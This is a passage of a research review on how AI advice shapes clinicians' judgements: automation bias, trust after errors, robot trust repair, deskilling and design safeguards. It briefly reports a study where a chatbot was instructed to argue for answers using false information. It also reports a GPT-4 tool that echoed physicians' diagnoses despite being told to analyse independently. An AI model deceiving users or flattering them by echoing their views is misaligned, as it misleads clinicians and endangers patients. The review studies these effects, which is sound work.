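*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant rating concern high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the rest.

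The display always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions of it: one with no AI, one with an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, one with AI notes that highlighted relevant readings, and one with both. Participants performed 53% to 67% better than they did without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

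A drop of more than 100% cannot be a drop in accuracy, because accuracy cannot fall below zero. The researchers' public accounts do not give the formula, but the figure could describe a reduction in the gap between a nurse's concern for emergencies and her concern for other patients. If she normally rates emergencies 8 and other patients 3, the gap is 5. Losing 100% of it would leave her equally concerned about both groups, and losing 120% would leave her one point more concerned about the other patients. Alternatively, the figure could describe an increase in her errors. A 120% increase would turn an error of 2 points without AI into one of 4.4 points with a very misleading prediction. Morey and colleagues write that nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, which fits a reversed gap better but does not confirm it.

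The highlighted readings did little to protect participants from a wrong AI prediction, even when the readings did not support it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo as saying that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The notes alone had a similar but weaker effect on performance. A resource nurse might therefore still follow a suggestion that the full whiteboard in front of her contradicts.

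Morey and colleagues found that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. They argue that the AI changed how participants assessed the patients, not how hard they tried. If so, the effect differs from automation bias in the sense of accepting a recommendation without checking it. Some of the misleading predictions were about patients whom nurses assessed easily without help, so the AI made nurses worse at assessments they could already do.

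The experiment provides limited evidence about working nurses. It included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether experience protects against wrong predictions, and most of the students were undergraduates. The largest losses came from the most misleading predictions, so a more typical mistake would probably do less damage. Participants rated their concern rather than accepting or rejecting predictions, so the results do not show how often people would accept bad advice.

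### Accepting advice they trusted less

Choudhury and colleagues measured acceptance directly in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Their 68 participants, 59 registered nurses and nine physicians, each read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients. Each description came with an AI-written diagnosis and recommendation, which the participant accepted or rejected. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong.

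Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0, far below the 2.4 on the labour ward, and a response bias (c) of about −0.5, a clear leaning towards acceptance. Participants still made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with the 48% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation.

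They also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. People can trust a recommendation less and still accept it if they accept anything that seems good enough. Suppose a nurse accepts every recommendation she rates above 4 for trust. If she gives right ones a 5 and wrong ones a 4.2, she has noticed a difference but accepts both. However, the study reports averages, so it does not show whether the people who accepted a wrong recommendation had doubts about it.

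Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections, all from the half of participants who had 45 seconds per case. Excluding these answers changes the results only slightly, with participants accepting 52% of wrong recommendations and rejecting 13% of right ones.

The sample is a more serious problem. The researchers recruited through a paid online panel and did not check anyone's licence or employer. They analysed 68 of the 113 people who started, and could not say how many of the other 45 were ineligible and how many had not finished. The task was also odd for nurses, who do not normally diagnose patients or choose their treatment. A nurse who cannot judge a diagnosis has some reason to defer to a system that seems able to, although these participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right.

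Wrong AI advice can also mislead clinicians on tasks closer to their own work. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, describes an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether wounds showed maceration, or skin damage from moisture. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, which would raise the accuracy of a clinician who is right half the time alone to about 91%. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice made clinicians less accurate than they were without help.

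Tajima also tried to work out how accurate an AI would have to be before nurses could use it safely. The simulation uses a simple formula:

error = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

Tajima's model suggests that AI needs to be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10% when a novice nurse faces a complex task. This assumes that the nurse follows about 94% of the advice at that accuracy. If she accepted only half of the wrong advice, as Choudhury and colleagues' participants did, 80% accuracy would be enough. The reliance figures come partly from lay people who predicted the outcomes of speed dates, and the formula leaves out mistakes that nurses make without the AI. Tajima presents the thresholds as illustrations, not standards, and hospitals should treat them the same way.

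### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Training doctors in the weaknesses of AI does not prevent wrong advice from affecting their answers. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources, or both. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

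In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval, 8 to 20). Both groups received sound recommendations for the other three cases, so if the whole gap came from the flawed cases, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read a flawed recommendation may have been larger.

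But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much worse doctors did with flawed advice than they would have done alone. Some of the gap may come from doctors not receiving correct advice, rather than from being misled. For example, a doctor who ignored a flawed recommendation and struggled with the case would score lower than one who received the right answer. The model's age matters less because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

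*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased answers greatly reduced the gains, and showing physicians the model's reasoning did not restore them.

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

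| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Like the trial in Pakistan, this study compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing the help of right advice. But it is very unlikely that inexperienced radiologists would have been right only 20% of the time without any suggestion.

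*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, so too much faith in machines may not be the only reason people follow wrong advice. A resource nurse might likewise be misled as easily by a colleague's poor suggestion as by a computer's, and an experiment that compares a robot only with a screen leaves out the colleagues who advise her now.

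### Rejecting good advice

When a system is usually right, clinicians may reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, although accepting bad advice gets most of the attention. If Choudhury and colleagues' participants behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would accept about 25 bad recommendations in every thousand and reject between 125 and 156 good ones, depending on how one counts the missing answers. Many of those rejections might do no harm, since a clinician can reject one good option and choose another, but the hospital would still have paid for advice that went unused.

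Specialists often prefer their own judgement. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with those of Küper and colleagues, who studied 223 dermatologists classifying skin images. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but not much on either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Automation bias in its purest form occurred only about 7% of the time. The AI still improved their overall performance, but could have helped more if they had changed their minds in the right cases.

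Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than people. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. This is compatible with the evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice. A dermatologist looking at a skin image usually has her own answer to defend, whereas a nurse asked for an unfamiliar diagnosis may have none.

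In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice for medical emergencies, twelve participants ignored the recommendations. Some did not trust the system because it could be wrong and they did not know how it was trained. But participants also worried that in real practice they might not feel free to ignore it. They thought departing from its plan could make colleagues distrust them or have legal consequences, and one suggested that junior doctors would find it harder to disagree. An emergency doctor described changing some decisions after seeing the recommendations, without always being sure the changes were right.

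Emergency nurses' views of AI triage, in which software helps decide who needs care first, also depend partly on whether they feel able to object. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, a survey across several hospitals, linked favourable attitudes to whether the system suited the task, whether nurses thought they could understand its recommendations, and whether they felt safe using it, questioning it and reporting concerns. The survey measured what nurses thought and intended, so it cannot show whether those who felt safe would reject more bad advice or might simply use the system more.

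### Dismissed alerts and sicker patients

Most hospital staff already get unrequested advice as alerts, and they dismiss many of them. A high dismissal rate can be reasonable. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are deteriorating. It detects 18 of them but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the other 980. Staff then receive 116 alerts, 98 of them false. A nurse who dismissed exactly those 98 would dismiss 84% of the alerts without making a mistake.

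Frequent false alarms risk causing alert fatigue, in which staff become so used to them that they dismiss real alarms too. In this example, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 84% of the time but miss all 18 patients the system had found. Strong and colleagues report that frequent false alarms and systems that fitted poorly into clinicians' work made reviewing AI output more burdensome and disrupted tasks. A robot that repeatedly interrupted a resource nurse with weak suggestions could likewise lead her to ignore its advice.

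Clinicians also say they trust AI less when patients are sicker. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians, 12 of them nurses, mostly from the intensive care units and emergency departments of one American health system. For stable patients on a ward, 75% said they would trust AI somewhat or strongly. That fell to 47% for deteriorating patients and 44% for critically ill ones. Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for the critically ill.

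Lower trust is well calibrated only if the AI is less reliable for sicker patients. The survey asked about hypothetical situations and did not test a particular system, so the clinicians may have been thinking mainly about the consequences of a mistake. Serious consequences are a good reason to check advice more carefully in an emergency, but not to assume that the advice is worse. On a labour ward, the same attitude could lead a nurse to accept advice about a planned induction but ignore advice when she is trying to find a bed for an urgent caesarean. The survey also recorded only stated attitudes, which may not match what clinicians do. Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though, on average, they trusted them less than the right ones.

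### Why the labour-ward clinicians accepted less bad advice

The labour-ward clinicians could see many of the errors. Some of the bad advice was impossible to follow, such as moving a patient into an occupied room, and clinicians could see this on the board. A wrong rating is less obvious from a mammogram. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment outside medicine in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work.

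Morey and colleagues' participants also had the relevant data on the screen, but vital signs need interpretation, so the results may only seem to be an exception. A nurse has to decide whether a slow rise in heart rate means anything, but can see at once that a room is occupied. Recognising the labour ward's workable but poor assignments is closer to interpreting vital signs.

People who know the task better also seem to resist wrong advice better. In radiography, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. In the wound experiment, participants with longer work experience were less susceptible to wrong advice, and experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues found a wider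 gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations among participants with more than ten years' experience.

Morey and colleagues disagree, arguing that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as experience, since ten years of nursing gives little practice diagnosing rare diseases. Nurses and doctors who worked on labour wards at least knew what the rooms were for and how many patients a nurse could manage, even if some had never been in charge of a ward.

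Time pressure explains less than one might expect about why clinicians follow wrong advice. The labour-ward clinicians worked through four simulated hours in ten minutes and still rejected most bad advice, while the doctors in Pakistan averaged more than 12 minutes per case and were still affected by it. Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted 51% of wrong recommendations with a 45-second limit and 49% without one, but the two groups saw different cases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among pathologists, but there were too few instances to rule out an effect, and it may have led those who did follow wrong advice to follow it more closely. None of these experiments reproduced the interruptions of a real shift.

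The order of the advice probably made a large difference. The labour-ward clinicians got their bad advice in unbroken runs. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and after that the wrong suggestions were mixed with correct ones. Choudhury and colleagues gave four correct recommendations first, then also mixed right and wrong ones. This pattern is closer to how a hospital system would go wrong, so the higher error rates in these experiments may be a better warning than the labour ward's 10%, even though the tasks were less like a resource nurse's job.

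Whether clinicians record a decision before seeing the advice also matters. The pathologists made an initial assessment before they saw the AI's suggestion, and the radiography study measured accuracy before and after the feedback. The effects in both studies were fairly small. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment did not have to record an assessment first, and the effect on them was much larger. This difference cannot explain the labour ward's low rate, because the clinicians there did not record a plan before hearing the advice either.

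These differences affect how much a robot's body could matter. On the labour ward, response bias was 0.17 lower with the robot than with the computer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it were real, it would raise acceptance of bad advice from 10% to about 13%. If clinicians already accepted half of the bad advice from a screen, as Choudhury and colleagues' participants did, it would raise acceptance to about 57%. A robot could therefore do more damage when advice is hard to check, but the labour-ward experiment mostly tested advice that was easier to check.

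## How trust changes with experience and after errors

Most of the clinicians in these experiments used an adviser for a single session. A resource nurse might hear hundreds of suggestions from the same robot, and her trust in it would change as she saw how they turned out.

### First impressions, successes and failures

In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), a study of automated driving, people who had good experiences with similar vehicles tended to start with more trust. Trust then rose gradually while the system was reliable, fell sharply after people saw it make a mistake, and slowly recovered if it made no more.

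Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much each success and failure affects trust. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures, then asked them 40 times which of two images they had seen before. Each time, participants chose an image, saw a program's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final choice was right, and then rated their trust in the program from 0 to 100.

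| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One wrong recommendation lowered trust about as much as three right ones raised it. Trust fell less if the participant had kept her own right answer, so people partly forgave errors that did no harm. On a ward, this could make trust depend on luck. In the invented example, putting the surgical patient in triage would have looked like good advice if nobody had arrived at 2.50.

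These participants were not clinicians, and they found out at once whether they were right. But Strong and colleagues also report healthcare studies in which trust collapsed after an error even though the AI was performing as well as expected. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, average trust fell at the first wrong recommendation, which came after four right ones. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review, found conflicting results on whether early errors damage trust more than late ones. The answer may depend on how serious the error is and what is at stake.

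### A formula for changing trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with a Beta distribution, which represents an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape, and a person's expected trust is

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. The starting values of α and β represent the first impression. Their ratio sets the initial trust, and the larger their total, the more experience it takes to change that trust.

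Suppose a nurse starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and weights each success by 1 and each failure by 3.

| | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| After five good suggestions | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| After one bad suggestion | 11 | 7 | 0.61 |
| After eight more good suggestions | 19 | 7 | 0.73 |

One failure cancels most of what five successes gained, and it takes eight more successes to make up for it.

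A failure can change trust more than a success does, even when both have equal weights. At a trust of 0.75, for example, α is three times β, so with small, equal weights a failure lowers trust about three times as much as a success raises it. A sharp drop after an error therefore does not by itself show that people overreact. However, when Guo and Yang fitted the formula to individual people, most also gave failures a larger weight than successes.

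Each new experience matters less as α and β grow, so trust eventually settles. If the robot is right a constant share r of the time, and the weights are wₛ for success and w_f for failure, trust approaches

r wₛ / [r wₛ + (1 − r) w_f]

In the example, a robot that is right 90% of the time would end up with a trust of 0.75.

Guo and Yang tested the formula on 39 people who looked for threats in images from simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. But the predictions used each person's first ten ratings and another rating every ten trials. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. Guo and Yang also did not compare the formula with the simple assumption that trust stays at the person's last rating. That assumption might work well once trust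 has settled.

The formula did not fit people whose trust swung widely, or the few who reported almost none throughout. Nobody seems to have tested it on clinicians. One of its assumptions is that people learn immediately whether the robot succeeded, which clinicians often would not.

### When advice gets worse after a good run

The formula also assumes that the robot's ability stays the same. On a ward, a software update or a new mix of patients could change it. If the Boston ward began to admit many more women with heart conditions, a program without information about which room had heart-monitoring equipment would give worse advice but sound just as confident.

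Suppose the nurse in the example has had 100 good suggestions in a row. Her α is now 106, her β is still 4, and her trust is 0.96. An update to the system then makes half of its suggestions bad. Even if she recognises every bad one, her trust takes 102 more suggestions, 51 of them bad, to fall to 0.5. A nurse who started with the faulty version would reach 0.5 after two suggestions.

If the experienced nurse recognises only half of the bad suggestions and counts the rest as successes, her trust never falls below 0.5. She may well miss half, because a long run of good suggestions gives her little reason to keep checking.

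People might notice a change in reliability sooner than the formula predicts. The formula weights last year's success as heavily as last night's failure, but a nurse who sees several errors in one shift may conclude that something has broken. Clinicians on the simulated labour ward seemed to adapt within a trial, though the bad advice they received came in unbroken runs, which are easier to spot.

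### Assistants that are consistently wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how an assistant's record affects whether people accept its next piece of advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot by text. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to give false information. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

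The table shows how many participants adopted the chatbot's answer in that last conversation. Participants who got feedback had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation.

| | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
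| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about, and the chatbot was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so adopting the chatbot's answer was always a mistake.

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the chatbot significantly less persuasive (the figures were 38% and 48%). This is worrying for a ward, where a resource nurse may never learn that a suggestion was poor. Feedback helped people resist a chatbot that had always been wrong, but two-thirds of those who had seen four right answers still gave up a correct answer of their own when the chatbot then made an error. An unannounced drop in quality is therefore dangerous even when users get feedback.

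Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust in these assistants and lose it when they see errors. Clinicians may be more cautious. A cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* said of AI, "It needs to prove that it works safely in our patients". But clinicians' stated trust may not match their behavior.

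The participants in the first three experiments were students, and nobody worked with a robot. Some participants in Experiment 3 received a one-line hint instead of a conversation with the chatbot, and a robot that simply names a room is more like the hint. The hints persuaded 17% of people, while the conversations persuaded 42%. A robot that could argue for its suggestions might therefore be harder to resist than the one on the simulated labour ward.

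### How people react when a robot fails

In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) recorded 41 people, including 12 nurses and medical residents, as they fetched items from a robotic crash cart. An operator secretly controlled the cart and made it fail in four ways. It told people to open "the drawer" without saying which one, responded three seconds late, pointed to the wrong drawer, or said it had not understood.

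After failures, people most often reported confusion (31% of trials), annoyance (26%) and frustration (20%). As the session went on, confusion became less common and frustration more common. When the cart worked, the most common reactions were surprise and relief, probably because most of the other trials had gone wrong.

Participants also chose how they would have liked the cart to recover. In 153 failed trials, they chose a request for clarification 74 times, an admission and correction of the mistake 59 times, and a specific instruction, such as the right drawer, 45 times.

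The data from Batra and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that people prefer spoken recovery to lights or movement. The survey for the first 102 of the 214 recordings offered only spoken options. The counts also conflict, since one table lists 10 choices of non-verbal recovery in the whole dataset and another lists 219 in part of it. Batra and colleagues also report both that preferences varied with the type of failure and that preferences did not vary significantly.

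The researchers did not measure trust, and their main results combine the clinicians with the other participants. The failures were also much easier to notice than poor staffing advice, since someone sent to the wrong drawer can see that the item isn't there.

### Whether repair makes trust more accurate

A robot can try to regain trust by speaking. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives examples for a delivery robot, such as an explanation ("I mixed up the room numbers") or an apology with a promise ("I'll make sure it doesn't happen again").

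Evidence on which trust repair strategies work is mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes research in which no strategy returned trust to its earlier level, although the robot kept failing, which may not have left enough time for trust to recover. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), an apology in which the robot accepts the blame can work better than a denial, which is sometimes worse than saying nothing. Apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate, and a broken promise reduces trust more than a failure after a simpler repair.

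Restoring trust is useful only if the robot's advice is reliable. Suppose a robot is right 95% of the time, but a nurse rejects all its suggestions after one error. An apology that restores her trust will help her. But if the error came from an update that made half of its advice wrong, the same apology will lead her to accept more bad suggestions.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked on construction-style tasks with a robot that was set up to fail and then apologise. They felt better about the interaction afterwards, but the apology only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. That seems sensible, because an apology does not show that anyone has fixed the fault.

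*When Robots Say No* cites an emergency simulation in which more people followed a robot when it tried to repair trust during its failure than when it tried afterwards. Getting more people to follow the robot was not necessarily a better result, because it had just failed.

A specific explanation, if true, could do more than a general apology to make trust accurate. If a ward robot reports that it confused two room numbers, the nurse has a reason to check its suggestions about rooms while still using its advice about staff. This could improve her sensitivity (d′), whereas a general apology would probably just shift her response bias. The results above mostly concern how much trust returned. To find out whether repair also makes trust more accurate, researchers would need to give people both good and bad advice afterwards and record how much of each they accepted.

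Correcting a fault and showing that the correction works gives people evidence of improvement. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) describes a robot that does this by learning quickly from a mistake and then performing better. Even so, trust may not rise to match the improvement. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites two studies in which patients thought AI could not learn from its mistakes the way people can. Choudhury and colleagues describe experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust sometimes fell even as a system improved. A nurse who had worked with a faulty version of a robot might keep rejecting its good advice long after engineers had repaired it.

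### Clinicians followed over months

Clinicians who use AI for months might also lose some of their ability to work without it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on a screen while a doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. But the study had no comparison group, so seasonal changes or differences between the two sets of patients may explain some of the drop.

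In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
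| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, neither group's odds of finding a polyp differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. This does not rule out some loss of skill, because the 95% interval for the experienced doctors runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a letter about a study by Okumura and colleagues, also presents the longer-term evidence as reassuring.

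Resource nurses have to remember who is where and anticipate what the ward will need next, which is a different skill from spotting polyps. They might get less practice at it if they mostly approved a robot's suggestions. No study seems to have followed charge nurses long enough to find out. There is also little evidence on whether hospital staff get used to a robot and start to ignore it.

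## Design features meant to prevent over-reliance

A nurse who has grown used to a robot may stop checking its advice, so designers have tried to make checking part of the decision. The best features improve her ability to tell good advice from bad (her sensitivity, or d′) instead of just making her stricter, which would lead her to reject more good advice too. Researchers have mostly tested these features on screens, often with doctors making diagnoses, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a robot on a ward.

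### Blocking impossible advice

A filter checks each suggestion against the ward's fixed rules before the robot speaks, so the nurse never hears a proposal to use an occupied room.

Gombolay and colleagues did not test a filter. If, as assumed earlier, half of the robot's bad advice was impossible and clinicians rejected all of that half, a filter would have removed none of the bad suggestions they accepted. Their d′ would have fallen from 2.44 to about 1.96 even though their judgement was no worse, because only the plausible errors, which are harder to catch, would have remained.

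A filter would still save time and protect a nurse who is too busy to look at the board. However, it would also hide obvious errors that warn people a system is working badly. The filter also depends on accurate data. If the system misreads the whiteboard and records a free bed as occupied, the filter will block a good option without the nurse knowing.

A ward robot could show on a screen which options it has ruled out and why. It should also announce when every option breaks a rule. Karraz and Shahin argue that the more clinicians trust a system, the more readily they assume its silence means nothing is wrong. A prompt to reconsider cannot help when the robot is silent, because there is no recommendation to reconsider.

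### Showing confidence or declining to advise

A confidence display shows clinicians how likely a suggestion is to be right, so they can focus on checking the doubtful ones. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. One group also saw the model's benchmark score and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each recommendation. The ratings were averaged across three language models from different families.

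The group with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval, 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the physicians saw the benchmark score and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors they would produce themselves.

Telling clinicians how certain an AI is can mislead them when the reported certainty is high. Jackson and colleagues found two studies of this feature. In one, it improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI reported high certainty.

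A system can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 hospital clinicians, who chose treatments in written cases of acute breathing failure. An AI rated the likelihood of three possible causes, each with its own treatment. For some clinicians, the AI replaced its wrong ratings with a message saying that it deferred to the clinician.

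| | No AI | Wrong rating shown | Rating withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong ratings prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have assumed that a patient did not have a condition if the AI gave no rating for it, even though each of them had ticked a box confirming that a missing rating did not mean this. The experiment also favored the AI, because the researchers knew the right answers and withheld every wrong rating, whereas a real system would show some wrong ratings.

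The labour-ward program could base its confidence on the margin between its best option and the next one. But that margin would reflect how consistently nurses had preferred such options in the past, so it could be wide even when the program lacked an important fact. If the robot declined to suggest a room, it should say that the room still needed a decision, because the nurse might otherwise assume there was no problem with it.

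### Explaining the advice

Explanations give the nurse reasons to compare with what she knows, but they have had mixed results with clinicians. Of the 13 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. Highlighting the relevant readings also did little to help the nurses in Morey and colleagues' experiment.

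*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which physicians did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, although doctors are used to such lists.

Explanations take time, especially when a robot speaks them aloud, and a fluent explanation can make a poor suggestion more convincing. A ward robot should probably keep to one or two facts that the nurse can check. For example, it could say that a suggested colleague has one patient, last examined an hour ago, instead of calling that colleague "the best match," which the nurse can't check.

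### Asking for the nurse's choice first

A nurse who chooses before hearing the robot's advice has to consider the problem herself, and any disagreement with the robot becomes obvious. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's.

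Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable answers, they were 94% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 96% for the other group, and 66% accurate when it was wrong, compared with 62%. If these figures are accurate, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. The differences are small and uncertain, but they look more like a general shift away from agreeing with the AI than better judgement.

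The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. The ear specialists and trainees in Yi and colleagues' study were much more willing to change their diagnoses, correcting 384 errors but also changing 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. However, they had made their first diagnoses three months earlier, so they had little reason to defend them.

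*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025) reports a trial of 70 physicians who saw an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. The AI-first group scored 85% and the other group 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. The AI, a customised GPT-4, performed better alone than physicians without it, so an order that made physicians more willing to accept its advice would tend to help. The trial was not designed to show which order protects people from wrong advice.

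Everett and colleagues also found that the AI tended to repeat the physicians' diagnoses, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently first. In a sample of cases, its diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial ones 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% of the time when it was not. A nurse who told such a system her plan might hear it repeated and take that as confirmation.

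The extra step did not significantly lengthen the task in either study, but the veterinary radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful. Patients may prefer this order. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about medical consultations were no longer averse to diagnostic AI when the physician had made an independent assessment first.

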